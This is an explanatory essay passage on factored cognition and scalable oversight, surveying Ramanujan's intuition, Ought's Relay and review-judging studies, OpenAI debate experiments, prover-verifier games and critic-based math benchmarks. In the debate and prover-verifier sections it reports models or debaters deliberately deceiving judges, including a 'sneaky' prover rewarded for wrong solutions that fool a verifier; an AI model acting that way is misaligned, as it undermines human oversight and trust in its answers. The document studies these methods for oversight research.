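On a podcast, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a well-known objection to factored cognition. The objection is that geniuses such as Ramanujan sometimes answered very hard problems immediately and could say little about how they did it, so their reasoning doesn't seem to split into parts.

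*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on an AI safety forum, recounts how Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the numbers to the left of x have the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside another fraction, and so on), which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, then asked himself which one, and it came to his mind.

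The answer to the original puzzle is easy to check. On a street of 288 houses, the numbers below 204 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers above it. A crowd could also find it without Ramanujan's insight. School algebra turns the condition into x² = n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of houses and x is the house number, and about 450 workers could each test one value of n. They would have a correct and justified answer, but not the general solution, in which (2n + 1)/2x is always one of the fractions produced by the continued fraction for √2. These include 17/12 for a street of 8 houses, 99/70 for 49 and 577/408 for 288.

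Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, thinks such flashes differ from ordinary thought only in scale. In his view, people call a judgement intuition when they can't explain it afterwards, but the steps of nearly all thinking are hidden. Most people see 5 × 8 and get 40 without noticing how. Many computer scientists know just as directly that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while other people have to keep doubling. Experts have a large stock of these mental operations, which they can't split further, and Ramanujan had some that nobody else could match.

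Harth concludes that factored cognition must either help workers acquire new operations or manage with the ones they already have. He thinks people usually acquire new operations through talent and long experience, which workers in such a scheme can't get. Expert workers start with a good stock of operations but can't add much to it.

Harth's argument explains why a novice doesn't think of the centre. It doesn't show that a tree of workers needs the same mental operation as an expert, because someone who starts at 2 and doubles nine times also gets 1,024. The dispute is therefore largely about how much work the tree would need. Nine doublings take little work, and so do 450 tests of house numbers, but replacing an expert's sense of what to try might take far more than anyone could manage.

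Defenders of factored cognition reply that they never expected a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way. In a larger tree, some workers could focus on strategy. One worker could ask how to approach the problem, and another could ask for the result of following that approach. Workers could also save strategies that worked, or train a model to suggest them.

For the groups with nine elements, 400 workers could each read one page of a 400-page algebra textbook and report any result that shows a group is commutative. One of them might find the fact about cyclic quotients, which would lead naturally to questions about the centre. The reply is therefore plausible for problems whose key ideas are already in books, but less convincing for a problem that needs a new idea, because that idea may not be on any page.

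The reply also means that failure with a few people is only weak evidence against the idea, since a larger tree might have succeeded. One defender says that Ought chose very hard tasks because success would have supported its plans for safe AI, not because failure would rule the idea out. That is a reasonable way to look for encouraging results, but it leaves sceptics with no agreed point at which to call the idea a failure.

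The forum post is about whether HCH could match the knowledge of an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised tree of unlimited size in which a person can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies in turn. The post's author accepts that people can verify Ramanujan's results by spelling out the reasoning, since mathematicians have confirmed most of them, but sees no reason why this should reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

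One commenter guesses that HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover functions and then reason in the same way, and that the resources this takes could grow much faster than those needed to run the prover. Another suggests a weaker standard, under which HCH would flag as problematic any computation it couldn't understand within a set budget. In a further comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, someone who admits to having read little about Ramanujan argues that his thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him.

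With the Riemann proof, the difference between verifying a result and reproducing the insight behind it began to matter in practice. Mathematicians had a justified answer long before most of them could have solved the next problem.

### Relay programming

Some of the experiments that followed measured whether answers were right, and others measured whether people or programs could tell good answers from bad ones. None gave participants a new problem requiring the same idea, so none measured whether workers or judges had learned to solve one.

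Ought (2018) started a short project called Relay to see how people would split up problems if they didn't have to use a tree of questions. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 programmers volunteered. They worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a computer program. One simple example is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

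Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but they didn't run a proper comparison. Fifteen of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, so many attempts ended before the players had spent as long as one person might need.

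The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. Another group's answer was wrong by only about 0.00000001. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that had no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

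Relay measured whether answers were right, since Project Euler checks only the final number. It was also a loose test of factored cognition, because the players could see the whole problem and all the earlier notes, so they weren't isolated, and most had little practice in dividing up work. In a comment on the post, one of the organisers said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question.

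Small mistakes can also spoil the result when the workers are AI models. EleutherAI, a research group, gave an early language model, GPT-3, arithmetic problems with operations nested inside one another. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting up the problems helped at every level, but accuracy still fell as they got deeper, because every step had to be correct. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so the percentages are only of historical interest. This experiment, too, measured whether the answers were right.

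### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested isolated judges more directly, using film reviews instead of mathematics. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for it. If the combined estimates for any step were too low, the whole argument failed.

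The main analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The table shows how often the method classified a claim correctly.

| What the judges saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| Separate steps with smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time, so 69% accuracy is a modest success. That figure is probably too high, because Ought chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%. The results don't show that the deeper arguments worked better than the shallower ones.

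Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of these cases, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread worldwide despite China's ban on the film. The smaller claims mentioned the politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that people were seeing the film. But the reviewer was pleased because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations.

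Sometimes the evidence against a claim was spread across the review. Words such as "kids" and "brats" made a group of activists sound like high-school students, although remarks elsewhere showed they were adults. Rebuttal quotations were limited to about 200 characters, too few to include those remarks. Isolated judges of a proof could have a similar problem if a symbol changed meaning between two distant passages, since each passage might look correct by itself.

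This study came closer than Relay to testing justified answers, because the judges had to decide whether evidence supported a claim. But it scored them only against the experts' verdicts, so a judge could be counted right for a bad reason. It also didn't test whether judges became better at evaluating other reviews.

### Physics puzzles before lay judges

Judges who follow a disagreement may spot a gap that isolated judges miss. In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debates between experts at OpenAI (*Writeup*). One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a question, while the other defended a worse answer by any means that might persuade. A judge without expert knowledge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

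They used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that depend on understanding more than on calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts in a glass of water, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same. If the ice weighs 90 grams, it floats by pushing aside 90 grams of water, and it melts into 90 grams of water. The bubble weighs almost nothing, so it makes the ice float higher without changing either amount.

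Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even when intelligent and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject. Barnes and colleagues then made the debaters break their arguments into short claims, choose a disputed one and debate only that, until the judge had a narrow question to settle. When debaters exploited vague wording, the researchers let each side question a copy of its opponent, played by a teammate, who didn't know how the debate had developed. The questioner could show the judge any inconsistent answers.

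These changes helped, but Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that experts often had good reason to be more confident in an answer than they could justify with steps a layperson could check.

The debates measured whether judges chose the right answer. A judge's choice could rest on a real justification or on which debater sounded more honest, and the 90% target doesn't distinguish the two. To find out whether judges had learned any physics, the researchers could have asked them what happens to the water level when the ice melts if it contains a lead weight instead of a bubble. The level falls because the lead pushes aside its own weight in water while it floats with the ice, but only its own volume once it sinks, which is about eleven times less water.

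### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI language model on school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but it began to write longer solutions and to solve the same question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

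Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In its helpful role, the larger model got rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In its sneaky role, it got rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the process repeated.

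After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the model solved more problems than it had at first. But in the main test it solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The contractors' judgements come closest to measuring justified answers, since they had to decide whether the given solution was correct. The test doesn't show that they understood the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish checking a solution from explaining how a model found it. School arithmetic is also an easy case, because most of the contractors could presumably have solved the problems themselves with more time, which someone checking a proof beyond her own ability can't do.

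Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a smaller model can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver's answers were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions' answers 56.9%. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was correct 22.3% of the time.

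Translation generally made the solutions shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They used small, old models and school arithmetic, where every step is familiar. Their experiment measured directly whether answers were right, but relied on the small model's judgement of whether they were justified. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof was a similar translation, and it left the central estimate unexplained. Finding a proof and then explaining it separately may prevent a loss of accuracy without making a difficult idea easy to explain.

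In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's written reasoning. They collected 84,396 solutions from 12 models to problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. They gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each correct solution and recorded when the small models could finish the problem correctly.

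More accurate models tended to write somewhat less helpful solutions, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh out of twelve for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and also the most helpful. Length alone didn't explain the rankings. They stayed broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues removed the portions in which the answer had already appeared.

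Of all these experiments, this one most resembles a test of transmission, because the weaker model had to do part of the work. But the model had to finish the same problem, so the experiment measured whether it could reach the right answer with help. With a small change, the experiment could test whether the model can solve the next problem. The researchers could show it a complete proof about groups with nine elements, take the proof away, and ask about the centre of a non-commutative group with 27 elements. They would also need to ask models that had never seen the proof, in case some already knew the answer.

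### Judging only the alleged errors

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to compare AI models on mathematics that people can't fully evaluate. Models write the questions, answer them and look for mistakes in one another's answers. A model acting as critic has to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a wrong line of algebra. Human judges then decide only whether the alleged mistake is real. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out so much that nobody can check it in a reasonable time.

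This relies on the fact that recognising an error is often easier than finding one. The students in Inglis and Alcock's experiment who missed the false claim about prime factors could have checked the counterexample, 9, in seconds if someone had pointed it out.

Marro and colleagues tried the method with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, making 352 questions, and the other seven models tried to answer each one, producing 2,464 answers. People with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science spent a total of about 90 hours deciding cases where the AI judges disagreed about an alleged error. The resulting ranking of the models correlated fairly well with their results on three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

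Marro and colleagues also tested each AI model as the judge in place of the humans. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, produced almost the same ranking as the human judges. Judging a specific objection therefore seems to require much less ability than solving the problem, at least for questions like these.

The method measures a weaker form of justified answer, counting an answer as correct if no critic has shown it to be wrong. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that better critics might still find a mistake. They used a stronger model to compare answers that no critic had shown to be wrong, and found that about 4% of pairs of answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong.

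Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, as the one in John Walter's argument about finite simple groups did. A group theorist can check the counterexample to Walter's argument without reading the rest of the classification, just as a novice can check an answer about the centre of a group with nine elements, but in both cases someone first has to know which part to check.
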